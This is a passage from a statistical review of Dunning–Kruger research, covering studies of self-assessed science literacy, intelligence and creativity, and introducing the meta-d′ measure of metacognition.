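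Nuhfer (2019), in *Paired Self-Assessment—Competence Measures of Academic Ranks Offer a Unique Assessment of Education*, repeated the comparison with more than 5,000 people, who estimated their scores after taking the test. Across the six ranks, average estimates correlated almost perfectly with average scores (r = .99). The averages for first-, second- and third-year students were close together and out of order, with clear increases for fourth-year students and for professors. As in the earlier data, estimates rose less steeply than in Nuhfer's drawing of the ideal.

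Nuhfer also formed random groups of 50 people from within each rank. In 81% of these groups the average estimate was within 3 points of the average score, and in groups of 200 it always was. Group averages can be this close even when individual estimates are not, because individual errors cancel out. In the 2017 data, individual errors had a standard deviation of 18.4 points. If such errors average zero, the average error of 50 people has a standard deviation of 18.4/√50, or 2.6 points, and will be within 3 points of zero in about 75% of groups. The group results confirm that people were not much biased on average, but provide little evidence of how well any one person knew their own score.

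### What a correlation of .60 is worth

The correlation between self-ratings and scores is better evidence of insight, since random numbers would give a correlation of about zero. It was .60 across all 1,154 people, and Nuhfer and colleagues found similar correlations among novices and among professors. The .60 is far above the .05 to .19 on the 1999 logic test and a little above the .54 on the grammar test. Measurement error also makes it slightly too low. With reliabilities of .84 and .93, the two measures could not correlate much above .88 even if people knew their own abilities perfectly, and correcting for this raises .60 to about .68.

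So people knew something about how they would do, and novices knew it as well as professors. The errors were still large, because a correlation of .60 leaves a lot of room for them. The spread of error depends on the correlation and on how widely the scores and ratings vary:

(spread of error)² = (spread of scores)² + (spread of ratings)² − 2 × correlation × spread of scores × spread of ratings

If scores and ratings both have a standard deviation of 20 points and correlate at .60, the errors have a standard deviation of 17.9, close to the 18.4 in the real data. If everyone had simply guessed the average score, the errors would have had the same standard deviation as the scores, 20 points. People's insight into their own performance made their estimates only about a tenth more precise than that. Even if the ratings had the ideal spread, a correlation of .60 could reduce the standard deviation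 of the errors by only a fifth.

Professors' errors varied less than novices', yet their ratings tracked their scores no more closely. The formula shows that this happens when a group's members resemble each other. If professors' scores and ratings each have a standard deviation of 10 instead of 20, the same correlation gives errors with a standard deviation of 8.9 instead of 17.9. Nuhfer and colleagues found that professors' scores varied less than students'. Professors' estimates were therefore closer to their actual scores in points, but professors were about as good as first-year students at judging where they ranked within their own group.

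### How much narrower the experts' errors are

Experts and novices in the study differed mainly in how widely their self-assessment errors were spread. In McGill Office for Science and Society's *The Dunning-Kruger Effect Is Probably Not Real*, Nuhfer says that both groups overestimate and underestimate themselves equally often, but "experts do that over a narrower range".

The team used the professors to set its standard for good self-assessment. Professors' estimates usually fell within 10 points of their scores, so the team called an error of up to 10 points "good". In 2016 the team reported that 74% of professors met this standard, according to Nuhfer, Fleisher and colleagues in *When is Metacognitive Self-Assessment Skill "Good Enough"?*. In 2017 it put the share at "over three-quarters". About 80% of professors were within 15 points, which became the limit for "adequate". The table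 applies the scale to everyone.

| Category | Size of error, in either direction | Share of the 1,154 |
|---|---|---|
| Good | up to 10 points | 53% |
| Good or adequate | up to 15 points | 66.2% |
| Marginal | 15 to 20 points | 10.5% |
| Inadequate | 20 to 30 points | 12.5% |
| Extreme | more than 30 points | 10.8% |

The paper reports the share of people rated "good" as 48.5%, but it also gives their number as 615 out of 1,154, which is 53%. Both figures are well above chance, since two random numbers between 0 and 100 fall within 10 points of each other about 19% of the time. But on a test where most people score near 75%, always guessing 75% would also do much better than chance, so a good part of the 53% may not require any insight into one's own knowledge.

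The people counted as "unskilled and unaware", who overestimated themselves by more than 30 points, made up 5.3% of the sample, or about 61 people. Slightly more people underestimated themselves by that much. The team takes this to refute the idea that poor performers grossly overestimate themselves, but it should have divided by the number of poor performers instead of the whole sample. Anyone who scored 70% or higher could not overestimate by more than 30 points, which rules out most professors and many students. If nearly all 61 people came from the bottom quarter, they were about a fifth of it. The share also depends on the cutoff, and under a draft of the scale the team counted fewer than 3%.

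Because professors set the standard, it matters why so many of them met it. One reason, as with Ana and Ben's quizzes, is that luck moves a skilled person's score less. For a person who has mastered a proportion *p* of the material, the standard deviation of the score on *n* questions is:

√(p(1 − p)/n)

With 25 questions, this is 9.5 points for someone who has mastered 65% and 6.0 points for someone who has mastered 90%. Suppose both people know their level exactly and state it. The first will be within 10 points of the actual score about 70% of the time, and the second about 97% of the time. Both have perfect self-knowledge, but the scale will rate the weaker person's self-assessment as less than good ten times as often. (The formula treats all questions as equally hard. Real questions differ, which makes the luck a little smaller.)

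However, test noise explains only part of the narrowing. At the sample's average score of 73.6%, its standard deviation is 8.8 points, which accounts for less than a quarter of the variance in people's errors. The rest comes from imprecision in people's self-ratings, which has a standard deviation of about 16 points. If that imprecision were the same for everyone, the total spread of errors would fall only from about 19 points at 65% mastery to about 17 at 90%. The difference between professors and everyone else looks bigger than that.

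The upper limit of the scale probably accounts for more, because people with high scores have little room to overestimate themselves. If a participant marks "high competence" for all 25 questions without thinking about each one, the self-rating is 100%. A professor who does this and gets 23 right has an error of +8 and a "good" self-assessment, while a first-year student who does the same and gets 16 right has an error of +36 and an "extreme" one. Professors can still greatly underestimate themselves, and their average error of −2.4 suggests that some did.

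Even after accounting for test noise and the ceiling, some of the narrowing may reflect real skill at self-assessment. A fairer comparison would use only the people who scored in the top quarter, about 50 novices and 51 professors, because they faced roughly the same noise and ceiling. If the professors' errors were clearly smaller than those of the novices, education or experience would seem to add something beyond skill at the test. The novices in that quarter would have had more good luck on average, though, so a more careful comparison would choose people by one test and measure their errors on another.

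### Men, women and advantaged students

Nuhfer and colleagues also compared groups of undergraduates. "First generation" means that neither parent went to college. The table shows students' first guess, based on a description of the test, and their survey rating, made after reading the questions. The average error of each is in brackets.

| Undergraduates | People | Score | First guess | Survey rating |
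|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 432 | 68.0 | 72.0 (+4.0) | 68.6 (+0.6) |
| Not first generation | 603 | 75.2 | 77.1 (+1.9) | 77.7 (+2.5) |
| Not interested in a science major | 329 | 63.9 | 71.0 (+7.1) | 63.9 (0.0) |
| Science major or considering it | 712 | 76.1 | 76.8 (+0.7) | 78.6 (+2.5) |
| English not first language | 160 | 63.5 | 70.1 (+6.6) | 61.7 (−1.8) |
| English first language | 879 | 73.8 | 75.9 (+2.1) | 76.1 (+2.3) |
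| Women | 664 | 70.6 | 72.9 (+2.3) | 70.3 (−0.3) |
| Men | 371 | 75.4 | 78.9 (+3.5) | 80.3 (+5.0) |

On the survey, students with a college-educated parent, an interest in science or English as a first language scored higher than the others but assessed themselves slightly less accurately on average. The team calls this a "reverse Dunning-Kruger Effect" but rightly treats the differences as too small to interpret, since the gap between +0.6 and +2.5 points amounts to half a question.

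Before reading the questions, however, the lower-scoring group in each of these three comparisons overestimated its score more. Students with no interest in a science major guessed 71%, which was 7 points too high. After reading the questions, they lowered their guess to 63.9%, exactly their average score. Students who were interested in science started with an accurate guess and then raised it.

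This is some of the best evidence in the study against a strong form of the dual-burden account. The weaker groups could tell from the questions that they would do worse than they had assumed, and they lowered their estimates by about the right amount. The result also suggests that part of the Dunning–Kruger pattern comes from people estimating their performance before they know what is on the test. However, only group averages are available, and the weakest individuals within each group may have revised their estimates much less.

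The gap between men and women is larger. Men's self-ratings were 10 points higher than women's, but their scores were only 5 points higher. Men overestimated their scores by 5.0 points, while women underestimated theirs by 0.3. The difference in scores may not be due to sex. In the sample of more than 17,000 undergraduates who took the same test, men and women did equally well. Women in the smaller sample were more likely than men to be first-generation students and to speak English as a second language, and less likely to be interested in science, all of which are associated with lower scores.

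Watson, Nuhfer and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Measures of Competence and Confidence Illuminate Impacts of Privilege*, found the same difference among 3,323 people, with women more accurate on average and men overconfident. People with minority sexual orientations scored higher than the majority but were less confident. In all but one of the ethnic groups, the average self-rating closely predicted the average score. Because these comparisons use average error, individual women's estimates may have been as far off as men's.

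### What academic rank stands for

Professors differ from first-year students in more than science literacy. They are older, have spent more years in education, and belong to the small minority who wanted to stay in academia and did well enough to earn advanced degrees and get academic jobs. If their self-assessment errors really are smaller, any of these differences could be the reason.

Nuhfer, Cogan, Kloock and colleagues gave the science literacy test to 17,382 undergraduates, 149 graduate students and 181 professors. Average scores rose with academic rank, but general education science courses did not raise them significantly. Institutions that admit students with higher entrance test scores also had higher averages. The team concluded that the whole experience of university improves scientific thinking more than single courses do. But they compared different people at each stage, and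 some of the weaker first-year students will have left before their fourth year, which would make average scores rise with rank even if nobody learned anything.

The same problem affects claims about self-assessment. Nuhfer compares institutions by plotting the average estimate against the average score for each undergraduate year. He takes a steep line to mean that students are gaining self-knowledge as well as science literacy, and a nearly flat line to mean that they are gaining only science literacy. But a steep line would also appear if the students who stayed enrolled had judged themselves well from the start. Nuhfer thinks accurate self-assessment develops slowly and takes more practice than one course can provide. Only studies that follow the same people over time can test this.

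Comparing academic ranks also cannot separate the effect of education from that of skill at the task, because the professors had more of both. The science test was close to their own work, since they had all earned advanced degrees that required reasoning from evidence. Their self-assessment errors could therefore have been narrower simply because they were good at this kind of question. The study did not test whether the same professors would judge themselves well at something they were bad at.

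### People who were only guessing

A newer study, *Unskilled but Aware of It* (Nuhfer and Fleisher, 2026), uses nearly ten times as many people. It analysed 11,229 scores, each with one estimate that the person made after finishing. In *Paired Cognitive and Affective Self-Assessment Measures* (2021), Nuhfer, Fleisher and colleagues had reported changing the test to collect scores and self-ratings together, which added less than a minute. For the 2026 study, Nuhfer and Fleisher also simulated 11,229 people answering at random, to see what the results of participants who weren't trying would look like.

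They concluded that at least 90% of participants took the test seriously and judged themselves imperfectly but reasonably well, and that these people were as likely to underestimate as to overestimate by modest amounts. This replicates the main 2017 result with a different kind of self-rating, although the test and the two lead researchers are the same. It also agrees with an earlier analysis of part of the team's database, *Metacognition and Mindset for Growth and Success*, in which Nuhfer, Fleisher and colleagues found a highly significant correlation between individual scores and estimates made after the test in more than 9,800 people.

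Nuhfer and Fleisher's new finding is that random guessers could account for nearly all the people who grossly overestimated themselves. A rough calculation shows how this might work. Suppose each question has four options, so that a person who clicks at random scores about 25%, and this person also gives a random self-estimate between 0 and 100. The estimate will be above 55, and so more than 30 points too high, 45% of the time. If 10% of participants behaved like this, 4.5% of all participants would be gross overestimators for that reason alone, compared with the 5.3% found in the 2017 study.

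This changes the team's position from 2017, when Nuhfer and colleagues wrote that guessing had almost no influence on the "extreme" categories and mattered mainly near zero error. But if the score and the self-rating are both random numbers between 0 and 100, they differ by more than 30 points 49% of the time, so people who aren't trying are much more likely to land in an extreme category than in the "good" one. The 2026 argument is better on this point. It also implies that studies with bored participants will exaggerate the Dunning–Kruger pattern, because those participants score low and have no reason to give a low estimate.

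Guessing does not explain all of the extreme errors. Someone who scores 25% can't underestimate their score by more than 30 points, yet 5.5% of the 2017 sample underestimated by that much. If guessers produced nearly all the gross overestimates in that sample, then the serious participants' large errors were almost all underestimates. That would also be a bias, and an odd one, since their smaller errors were balanced.

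Nuhfer and Fleisher also argue that many low scorers knew they had done badly, and that this removes support for the dual-burden account. It does refute the popular version, that incompetent people are always oblivious. But Kruger and Dunning claimed only a tendency, which can exist even if many low scorers know they did badly. Testing that claim means checking whether low scorers recognize a poor result less often than equally serious high scorers recognize a good one.

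The simulation shows that guessers could have produced the gross overestimates, but not that they did. A student who clicks at random and then types 70% leaves the same record as one who misunderstands how science works, answers carefully and believes that 70% is right. Kruger and Dunning described the second kind of student. A total score and a single estimate can't distinguish the two, but response times, or a few questions that anyone reading them would answer correctly, might.

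## Self-rated intelligence against measured intelligence

Nuhfer's team grouped people by academic rank instead of test score. Another solution is to skip grouping, plot each person's self-rating against their score, and examine the pattern. Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020), in *The Dunning-Kruger effect is (mostly) a statistical artefact*, did this for intelligence, one of the broadest competences psychologists measure. Their 929 participants were volunteers from the general community rather than students at one selective university.

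Participants first rated their intelligence "compared to other people" by marking one of 25 boxes in a row. Labels divided the row into five bands, from very low to very high. They then took the Advanced Progressive Matrices, a test in which each question shows a set of patterned figures with one piece missing. Gignac and Zajenkowski used published norms to convert the test scores to IQ points, a scale on which the population averages 100 with a standard deviation of 15. They also converted the self-ratings, at five points per box, so that box 1 became 40, box 13 became 100 and box 25 became 160.

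The average measured IQ was 101.7, while the average self-rating was 123.8. The published statistics imply a correlation of about .28 between the two, so people knew only a little about their own intelligence. When people were grouped into quarters by measured IQ, the pattern was roughly the same as in Kruger and Dunning's 1999 study. A post on the online forum LessWrong, *The Dunning-Kruger of disproving Dunning-Kruger*, gives averages read off the published graph. People in the bottom quarter had an average IQ of about 84 and rated themselves at about 120, while those in the top quarter averaged about 115 and rated themselves at about 130.

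### Scatter and curvature

Gignac and Zajenkowski argued that dividing people into quarters by score cannot distinguish a lack of insight from regression to the mean and optimism shared by people at all score levels. They proposed two other tests, both based on the straight line that best predicts self-ratings from scores.

For the Glejser test, researchers measure how far each person's self-rating lies above or below the regression line and correlate the sizes of these distances with the scores. If less able people judge themselves more erratically, the distances will be larger at low scores and the correlation will be negative.

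For quadratic regression, researchers add a squared term to the equation of the line:

self-rating = a + b × score + c × score²

If c is zero, the line is straight. If c is positive, the line is flatter at the bottom than at the top, so self-ratings hardly change with ability among low scorers but follow it more closely among high scorers.

Random error alone produces neither wider scatter at one end of the scale nor a bend in the line. If everyone's estimate is 60 + 0.3 × (rank − 50), as in the earlier formula, plus a random error of the same typical size, the points scatter equally around a straight line. Shared optimism raises the whole line and poor self-knowledge makes it less steep, but neither changes its straightness or the evenness of the scatter. Luck in the test doesn't bend the line either, provided that ability and luck both follow bell curves and luck affects scores equally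 at every level of ability. Wider scatter at one end or a bend therefore needs some further cause, possibly a special lack of insight among the unskilled.

Gignac and Zajenkowski found no significant evidence that self-ratings fall further from the regression line at lower IQs, or that the line curves. The Glejser correlation, which tests the first possibility, was −.05 and not statistically significant, and they called the relationship between self-ratings and scores "essentially entirely linear". If the distances from the line follow a bell curve, a correlation of −.05 means that the average distance grows by about 4% for each standard deviation that measured IQ falls, which is less than half a point on an average of about 11. A sample of 929 can't rule out an effect twice as large, but that would still be small.

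Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020) wrote that people mispredicted their intelligence to an equal degree across the whole range. This is true of the spread of errors, which hardly varied with ability, but the average signed error varied a lot. The Glejser test they used measures distances from the fitted line, and that line is itself far from people's measured IQ. Calculated from the published averages, spreads and implied correlation, the line predicts that people with an IQ of 80 will rate themselves at about 116 and people with an IQ of 120 at about 130, so the first group's ratings are 36 points too high on average and the second group's 10 points too high. Individual ratings scatter around both averages with the same standard deviation, about 13.6 points.

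### What a straight line rules out

A straight line is also consistent with a modest version of the dual-burden account. Suppose people taking a test of 20 questions recognise all their right answers but notice only half their mistakes. Someone with 4 right answers will count 8 of their 16 mistakes as correct and estimate a score of 12. People who score 10 and 16 will estimate 15 and 18. These estimates lie on a straight line, although the weakest person overestimates by 8 points and the strongest by only 2.

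Now suppose that the weakest person notices a quarter of their mistakes, the middle one half and the strongest three quarters. Their estimates become 16, 15 and 17, so the line is nearly flat at the bottom and then rises. Quadratic regression can therefore detect that unskilled people are worse at noticing their mistakes, but it can't detect the simpler problem that they make more mistakes and so have more to overlook.

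The Glejser test has the opposite weakness. In the example where everyone notices half their mistakes, low scorers have more mistakes to notice or miss, so chance scatters their estimates more widely. The Glejser correlation is therefore negative, although nobody is worse at noticing any given mistake. The test also ignores whether people err upwards or downwards, which is why Gignac later argued that quadratic regression is the clearer of the two.

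The 929 volunteers rated themselves before they had seen a question, so neither example quite describes them. With no answers to judge, they must have relied on what they already believed about their intelligence from school, work or comparison with friends. The study is good evidence about whether less intelligent people have unusually distorted beliefs about themselves, but weaker evidence about whether people can tell when their reasoning has gone wrong, which is the ability at the centre of the 1999 account.

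### How many IQ points is box 20 worth?

Hiller (2023), in *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski*, objected to how Gignac and Zajenkowski converted the 25 boxes into IQ points. A person who marks box 20 probably means that they are brighter than about 80% of people, which corresponds to an IQ of about 112, but Gignac and Zajenkowski recorded 135, which only 1% of people exceed. Hiller proposed treating each box as a percentile and looking up the matching IQ.

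| Box marked | IQ in the original study | IQ under Hiller's conversion |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60 | 86.3 |
| 10 | 85 | 95.4 |
| 13 | 100 | 100.0 |
| 17 | 120 | 106.2 |
| 19 | 130 | 109.7 |
| 20 | 135 | 111.6 |
| 23 | 150 | 119.2 |
| 25 | 160 | 130.8 |

Hiller argues that the original conversion makes low scorers look more accurate and high scorers less accurate than they are. For someone who marks box 10 and has an IQ of 84.5, the original conversion gives an overestimate of half a point and Hiller's gives about 11 points. For someone who marks box 23 and has an IQ of 115.5, the overestimates are 34.5 and about 3.5 points. Hiller also points out that high scorers normally underestimate themselves, but in this study they overestimated themselves. The LessWrong post makes the same objection and compares the two measures as percentiles instead. With Hiller's percentile for each box, the bottom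 quarter of scorers ranks at about the 14th percentile and places itself at about the 66th, while the top quarter ranks at about the 84th and places itself at about the 74th. Together these figures reproduce the classic Dunning-Kruger graph.

The criticism is right about signed errors (self-rated minus measured IQ), because the average self-rated IQ of 123.8 depends on an assumption about what the boxes meant. That average is therefore poor evidence that people overrate themselves by 22 points. But the two tests don't use signed errors. Multiplying every box number by five changes neither the Glejser correlation nor the curvature of the line, and Gignac and Zajenkowski noted in their original paper that the raw box numbers gave the same results.

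Hiller's conversion could still matter because it moves the middle boxes closer together and the outer ones further apart, which can turn a straight line into a curve. With rating scales in general, nobody knows whether the step from box 13 to 14 means as much as the step from 23 to 24. But the conversion could have changed little in these data, because the average self-rating rose only from about box 17 in the bottom quarter to about box 19 in the top quarter, and Hiller's scale is almost linear over that range.

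In their reply, *Still no Dunning-Kruger effect* (2023), Gignac and Zajenkowski reran the analysis with Hiller's conversion and again found no support for the Dunning–Kruger hypothesis. Hiller had also recommended that researchers ask for percentiles directly or show participants a bell curve of IQ scores. Gignac and Zajenkowski cited one earlier study that used percentiles and said it too largely failed to support the hypothesis. Hiller had conceded that the conversion rested on an untested guess about what participants had in mind, so the reanalysis settles the dispute about this dataset fairly well.

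Greenberg and Cobeta asked 1,817 people in the United States how many of 100 people of their own age and gender they would beat on an IQ test. The lowest-scoring quarter said 63 on average, and the highest-scoring quarter said 70. A companion analysis, *Does the Dunning-Kruger effect exist* (Erceg, Greenberg and Cobeta, 2024), used the percentile estimates that participants gave after each set of tasks. These estimates were almost flat among low scorers and rose among high scorers, and both the Glejser test and quadratic regression supported a Dunning–Kruger effect. It is hard to know how much weight to give these effects without their sizes, and the researchers themselves are unsure how to interpret them.

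### Verbal, numerical and spatial ability

Hofer, Mraulak and colleagues (2022), in *Less-Intelligent and Unaware?*, avoided the conversion problem by having 281 participants rate their general, verbal, numerical and spatial intelligence on an IQ slider from 55 to 145. Participants first saw the bell curve of IQ scores with a short explanation. After rating themselves, they took a 20-question test each for verbal, numerical and spatial intelligence, and the average of the three scores served as the measure of general intelligence.

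| Intelligence | Average self-estimate | Average measured IQ | Bottom quarter overestimated most? | Glejser correlation | Sign of a curve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 109.3 | 108.8 | Yes | −.06 | No |
| Verbal | 109.2 | 112.0 | Yes | −.17 | Weak |
| Numerical | 103.4 | 113.3 | No | +.04 | Only because of one participant |
| Spatial | 102.9 | 102.1 | Yes | +.03 | No |

The participants rated their intelligence above average, and their measured scores were too. When they rated themselves on a slider that showed the real distribution of IQ, the 22-point overestimate found in the earlier study did not appear. However, most of them were university students, who may know more about where they stand.

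Comparing participants by quarters showed the Dunning–Kruger pattern in three of the four abilities, but the newer tests supported it only for verbal intelligence. The Glejser correlation for verbal intelligence was −.17 and statistically significant, meaning that the typical distance from the regression line grew by roughly 13% for each standard deviation that verbal IQ fell. The curve was also statistically significant by the standard calculation, but it was not clearly different from zero when the researchers recalculated the uncertainty by resampling their participants 2,000 times. Gignac and Zajenkowski had recommended counting data as support only if both tests are positive, and by that rule the verbal result does not count as support.

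Hofer and colleagues suggest that people may find it harder to admit weakness in verbal ability because they care more about it. That is possible, but one clear result out of eight tests could also be due to chance. The verbal test was the least reliable of the three, at .65, and self-estimates of verbal IQ barely correlated with scores. Few participants had low scores, which is a serious weakness in a study of low scorers.

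They also found that people's estimates of their general intelligence correlated .29 with their score in their best area and only .12 with their score in their worst. The difference was smaller and not significant among people with the largest gaps between areas, so the finding needs replication. But if people think of their strengths when they rate their intelligence, some of the apparent error in Gignac and Zajenkowski's study comes from comparing a broad self-rating with scores on a single kind of puzzle. For example, a volunteer with a large vocabulary who is poor at matrices may have reasonably rated herself as bright.

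### Creative thinking

Creative work has no answer key, so people might judge their own especially badly. Lebuda, Hofer and colleagues (2024) tested this in *No strong support for a Dunning–Kruger effect in creativity*, which reports two online studies with 425 and 317 people. Participants thought of unusual uses for objects such as a brick or a car tyre. Five or six raters scored every idea from 0 to 4, and each person's score was the average of their three best ideas. Before and after the tasks, participants rated from 0 to 100 how creative their ideas were and how they compared with other people's.

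The correlations between ratings and scores were low, between .14 and .31. They were higher after the tasks than before them in both studies, so people learned a little about their ability by doing the tasks. People were not optimistic when they compared themselves with others, placing themselves on average between the 43rd and 46th percentiles.

Across the two studies and four kinds of rating, the bottom quarter overestimated its percentile by 24 to 38 points, and the top quarter underestimated its own by 30 to 38. The top quarter had the larger error in six of the eight comparisons, whereas in 1999 the bottom quarter did. Lebuda and colleagues count all eight as support for the Dunning–Kruger effect under the traditional analysis, because the lowest scorers overestimated themselves most. But regression to the mean would produce larger errors at the top in a slightly pessimistic group, as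 when the 60 in the earlier formula becomes 40.

Quadratic regression found a curve in only one of the eight comparisons, where it explained an extra 1% of the variation in self-ratings. In the same comparison in the second study, it explained less than an extra 0.1%. The Glejser correlations were all negative, from −.045 to −.134, and four of the eight were statistically significant. The correlation was significant in both studies only for ratings made after the tasks and relative to other people.

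All eight correlations point the same way, which hints at a small real effect, though the four ratings in each study came from the same people and are not independent. At a correlation of −.10, about the average here, the typical distance from the line grows by 7 or 8% for each standard deviation that creativity falls. Lebuda and colleagues calculate that a study would need more than 780 people to detect an effect of this size reliably, and they doubt it would matter much in practice. The narrowing is also much smaller than Nuhfer's professors seemed to show, though the ceiling on their test probably accounted for part of the narrowing in their scores.

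### Representative samples

Samples of students and volunteers include few people with low ability, so larger samples drawn from the whole population matter here. Curtis Dunkel, Joseph Nedelec and Dimitri van der Linden (2023) repeated Gignac and Zajenkowski's analysis on a nationally representative American survey and found a small but statistically significant curve, which fit the data 1.1% better than a straight line.

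The study measured self-rated intelligence with only two questions. One offered six answers, from "moderately below average" to "extremely above average", and the other offered four, from "not at all intelligent" to "very intelligent". The researchers added the answers together and rescaled the totals to an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Hiller objects that this forces self-ratings to have the same average and spread as IQ, whatever people meant. The rescaling can't create a curve, but it removes any general tendency for people to overrate themselves, so the study can't show how far they did. A bigger problem is that the answers are crude. If hardly anybody is willing to choose an answer below "about average", people of low and fairly low intelligence will give the same one, and the line relating self-rated to measured intelligence will flatten at the bottom.

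Adamecz, Ilieva and Shure (2025), in *Revisiting the Dunning-Kruger Effect*, used better measures, drawn from a British study of about 17,000 people born in one week of 1970. They combined 18 tests taken at ages 5, 10 and 16 into one measure of ability, which greatly reduced the effect of luck on any single test. They measured self-assessed ability with seven questions asked at ages 10 and 16, such as whether the child was good at mathematics or clever. The analysis covers the 4,429 people with enough answers, and weighting the sample to correct for dropouts did not change the conclusion.

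Self-assessed and measured ability correlated at .50, well above the .33 that a meta-analysis of 41 studies found for intelligence. The line was clearly curved. With both measures set to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, it was:

self-assessment = −0.119 + 0.553 × ability + 0.119 × ability²

By this equation, children two standard deviations below average in ability rated themselves 0.75 standard deviations below average, where a straight line would have put them 1.0 below. They therefore overrated themselves by 1.25 standard deviations relative to the group. The ordinary pull towards the middle accounts for 1.0 of that, and the curve for only 0.25. Children two standard deviations above average rated themselves at +1.46, where a straight line would give +1.0. The curve therefore reflects very able children recognising their ability at least as much as weak children failing to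 recognise their weakness.

Adamecz and colleagues say the effect may be larger than people had thought, because adding a squared term improved the model's fit by 10%. That is a relative improvement. The share of variation in self-assessment that the model explains rose from 25.0% to 27.6%, or 2.6 percentage points. Gignac and Zajenkowski proposed 2 to 4% as the smallest effect worth caring about. If their threshold refers to the share of all variation, the curve in the British data only just meets it.

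The size of the curve also depends on the units. When Adamecz and colleagues converted both measures to percentiles, the improvement in fit fell from 10% to about 2%. A curve that shrinks this much when the scale changes may be partly a product of the scale, so Hiller's general warning applies more here than it did to Gignac and Zajenkowski. Other checks suggest that the curve is real. It remained when the researchers left out the tests taken at age 5. It also remained when they dropped the top and bottom 5% or 10% of the ability range, so a few extreme cases did not produce it.

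Girls rated themselves about 0.3 standard deviations lower than boys of the same ability at every level, but the curve had about the same shape for both sexes. In Nuhfer's science data, men also rated themselves higher than women relative to their scores. Adamecz and colleagues write that the Dunning–Kruger effect comes from men relatively overestimating and women relatively underestimating themselves, but their own results contradict this. A gap that is equally wide at every level can't bend the line, and the line bends within each sex separately. The gap does affect who looks overconfident. The average girl in the second-lowest quarter of ability rated herself below her measured standing, while boys did so only at higher levels of ability.

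The children were also judging their schoolwork after years of marks and comparison with classmates. Adults who rate their general intelligence in a survey get much less feedback, which may be one reason the correlation was higher in the British data.

### The few people at the bottom

If the line relating self-rated to measured intelligence does bend, the bend may affect very few people. Gignac (2024), in *Rethinking the Dunning-Kruger effect*, estimated how many by comparing the straight line with a flexible curve that follows the data closely. The gap at a given ability shows how much more people overrate themselves than regression to the mean and shared optimism would predict.

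Gignac first simulated data with what he considered a plausible Dunning–Kruger effect. The extra overestimation reached 20 IQ points at an IQ of 55 (0.14% of the population scores lower) and 7 points at an IQ of 70 (2.3% scores lower). He then analysed two real samples of about 3,500 people each, who had taken tests of grammar and logical reasoning. The extra overestimation was at most 7 to 9 percentile points and occurred in only about 0.2% of participants, or roughly seven people in each sample. All of them had scored no better than random guessing.

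Gignac concludes that researchers are unlikely ever to show a meaningful effect in an appreciable part of the population. This conclusion is fair for the bend in the relationship between self-rated and measured intelligence, but it does not cover overestimation in general. Gignac measures the extra error from a straight line that already runs far above the true scores of weak performers, so people well above an IQ of 55 can still overestimate themselves greatly. The quarter of participants who averaged an IQ of 84 and rated themselves at 120 would not count as affected.

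The scores of the handful of people at chance level are also hard to interpret. Some may have had very low ability, and others may have clicked through the test without reading it, like the random guessers whom Nuhfer and Fleisher simulated. Gignac estimates that test scores at the extremes have a reliability of only about .40, because most questions are far too hard or far too easy to measure people there well. Self-ratings will follow such unreliable scores less closely, so the line will flatten at the ends even if insight is the same throughout. Noise produces a straight line only if it is equally large at every level of ability, which is not the case at the very bottom of these tests.

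## Puzzles with a confidence rating after every answer

The intelligence studies compared one self-rating per person with one score, so an accurate self-rating may be only a lucky guess. An inaccurate one is also hard to interpret. In Fleming and Lau's example, people rate their own memory from 1 to 10. Someone whose rating is far above their test results may not notice when their memory fails, or may notice and not want to admit it.

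Researchers separate these possibilities by asking for a confidence rating after every answer. *The future of metacognition research* calls these ratings "local" and contrasts them with "global" judgements about a whole exam or ability. The two influence each other. For example, a student who feels sure of one answer will probably think slightly better of the whole exam.

### From right answers to d′

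The usual measures come from signal detection theory, a framework from the study of perception. In a simple case, each puzzle has one possible answer on the left and one on the right. The theory assumes that every puzzle gives a person noisy evidence for one side or the other, which sometimes points the wrong way. Over many puzzles, the evidence forms one bell curve when the left answer is correct and another when the right answer is. The distance between the curves, in standard deviations, is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"). It measures how well the person does the task, and a value of zero means they are guessing.

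d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is how often the person chooses "left" when left is correct, and the false-alarm rate is how often they choose "left" when left is wrong. The function z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve. For someone with a hit rate of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 25%, d′ is 0.67 − (−0.67), or about 1.35.

The percentage of right answers is simpler than d′, but it mixes ability with any habit of favouring one side. A person who favours the left, with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 50%, gets 70% of the puzzles right and has a d′ of 1.28. Someone who favours neither side and also gets 70% right has a d′ of only 1.05.

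### From confidence to meta-d′

Fleming and Lau explain that a general tendency to give high or low ratings distorts the obvious measure of insight, the correlation between confidence and being right. Someone who rates every answer low out of modesty will show no correlation, even if they know exactly which answers are wrong. The correlation also depends on how well people do the task.

Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau devised a measure called meta-d′ to deal with both problems. It relies on a hypothetical ideal judge, whose confidence reflects all the evidence behind each answer. For any value of d′, signal detection theory predicts how often this judge will feel sure after a right answer and after a wrong one. Researchers work out what d′ the ideal judge would need to produce a real person's ratings. That value is the person's meta-d′, which measures metacognitive sensitivity on the same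 scale as task performance.

Dividing meta-d′ by d′ gives metacognitive efficiency. A value of 1 means that the person's confidence reflects all the evidence they used to answer, and a value of 0.7 means that it reflects only 70% of that evidence.

Two invented people, Cara and Dev, each solve 100 two-choice puzzles and mark every answer "sure" or "unsure".

| | Cara | Dev |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 75 | 75 |
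| "Sure" after a right answer | 53 of 75 | 50 of 75 |
| "Sure" after a wrong answer | 10 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| "Sure" in total | 63 | 63 |
| d′ | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| meta-d′ | about 1.35 | about 0.67 |
| Efficiency | about 1 | about 0.5 |

Cara and Dev got the same score and were sure equally often, so they might well give the same estimate of their total. A global self-estimate would then show no difference between them, even though Cara's confidence carries twice as much information about her answers. Cara was still sure of 10 of her 25 mistakes. Misleading evidence can be as strong as good evidence, so even an ideal judge will be confident about some wrong answers.

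Metacognitive bias is the midpoint between a person's average confidence after right answers and their average confidence after wrong ones. The two averages get equal weight because people usually feel surer when they are right. Otherwise, strong performers would look more confident partly because they have more right answers. Cara was sure of 71% of her right answers and 40% of her wrong ones, so her bias is 55%, while Dev's is 59%.

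These measures distinguish two meanings of "lack of insight". If a strong solver has a d′ and meta-d′ of 2, and a weak solver has a d′ and meta-d′ of 1, both have an efficiency of 1. The weak solver is worse at spotting mistakes only because they have less information about the puzzles. If the weak solver's meta-d′ is 0.5, they also make worse use of the information they have. Fleming and Lau pointed out that the 1999 results fit either description.

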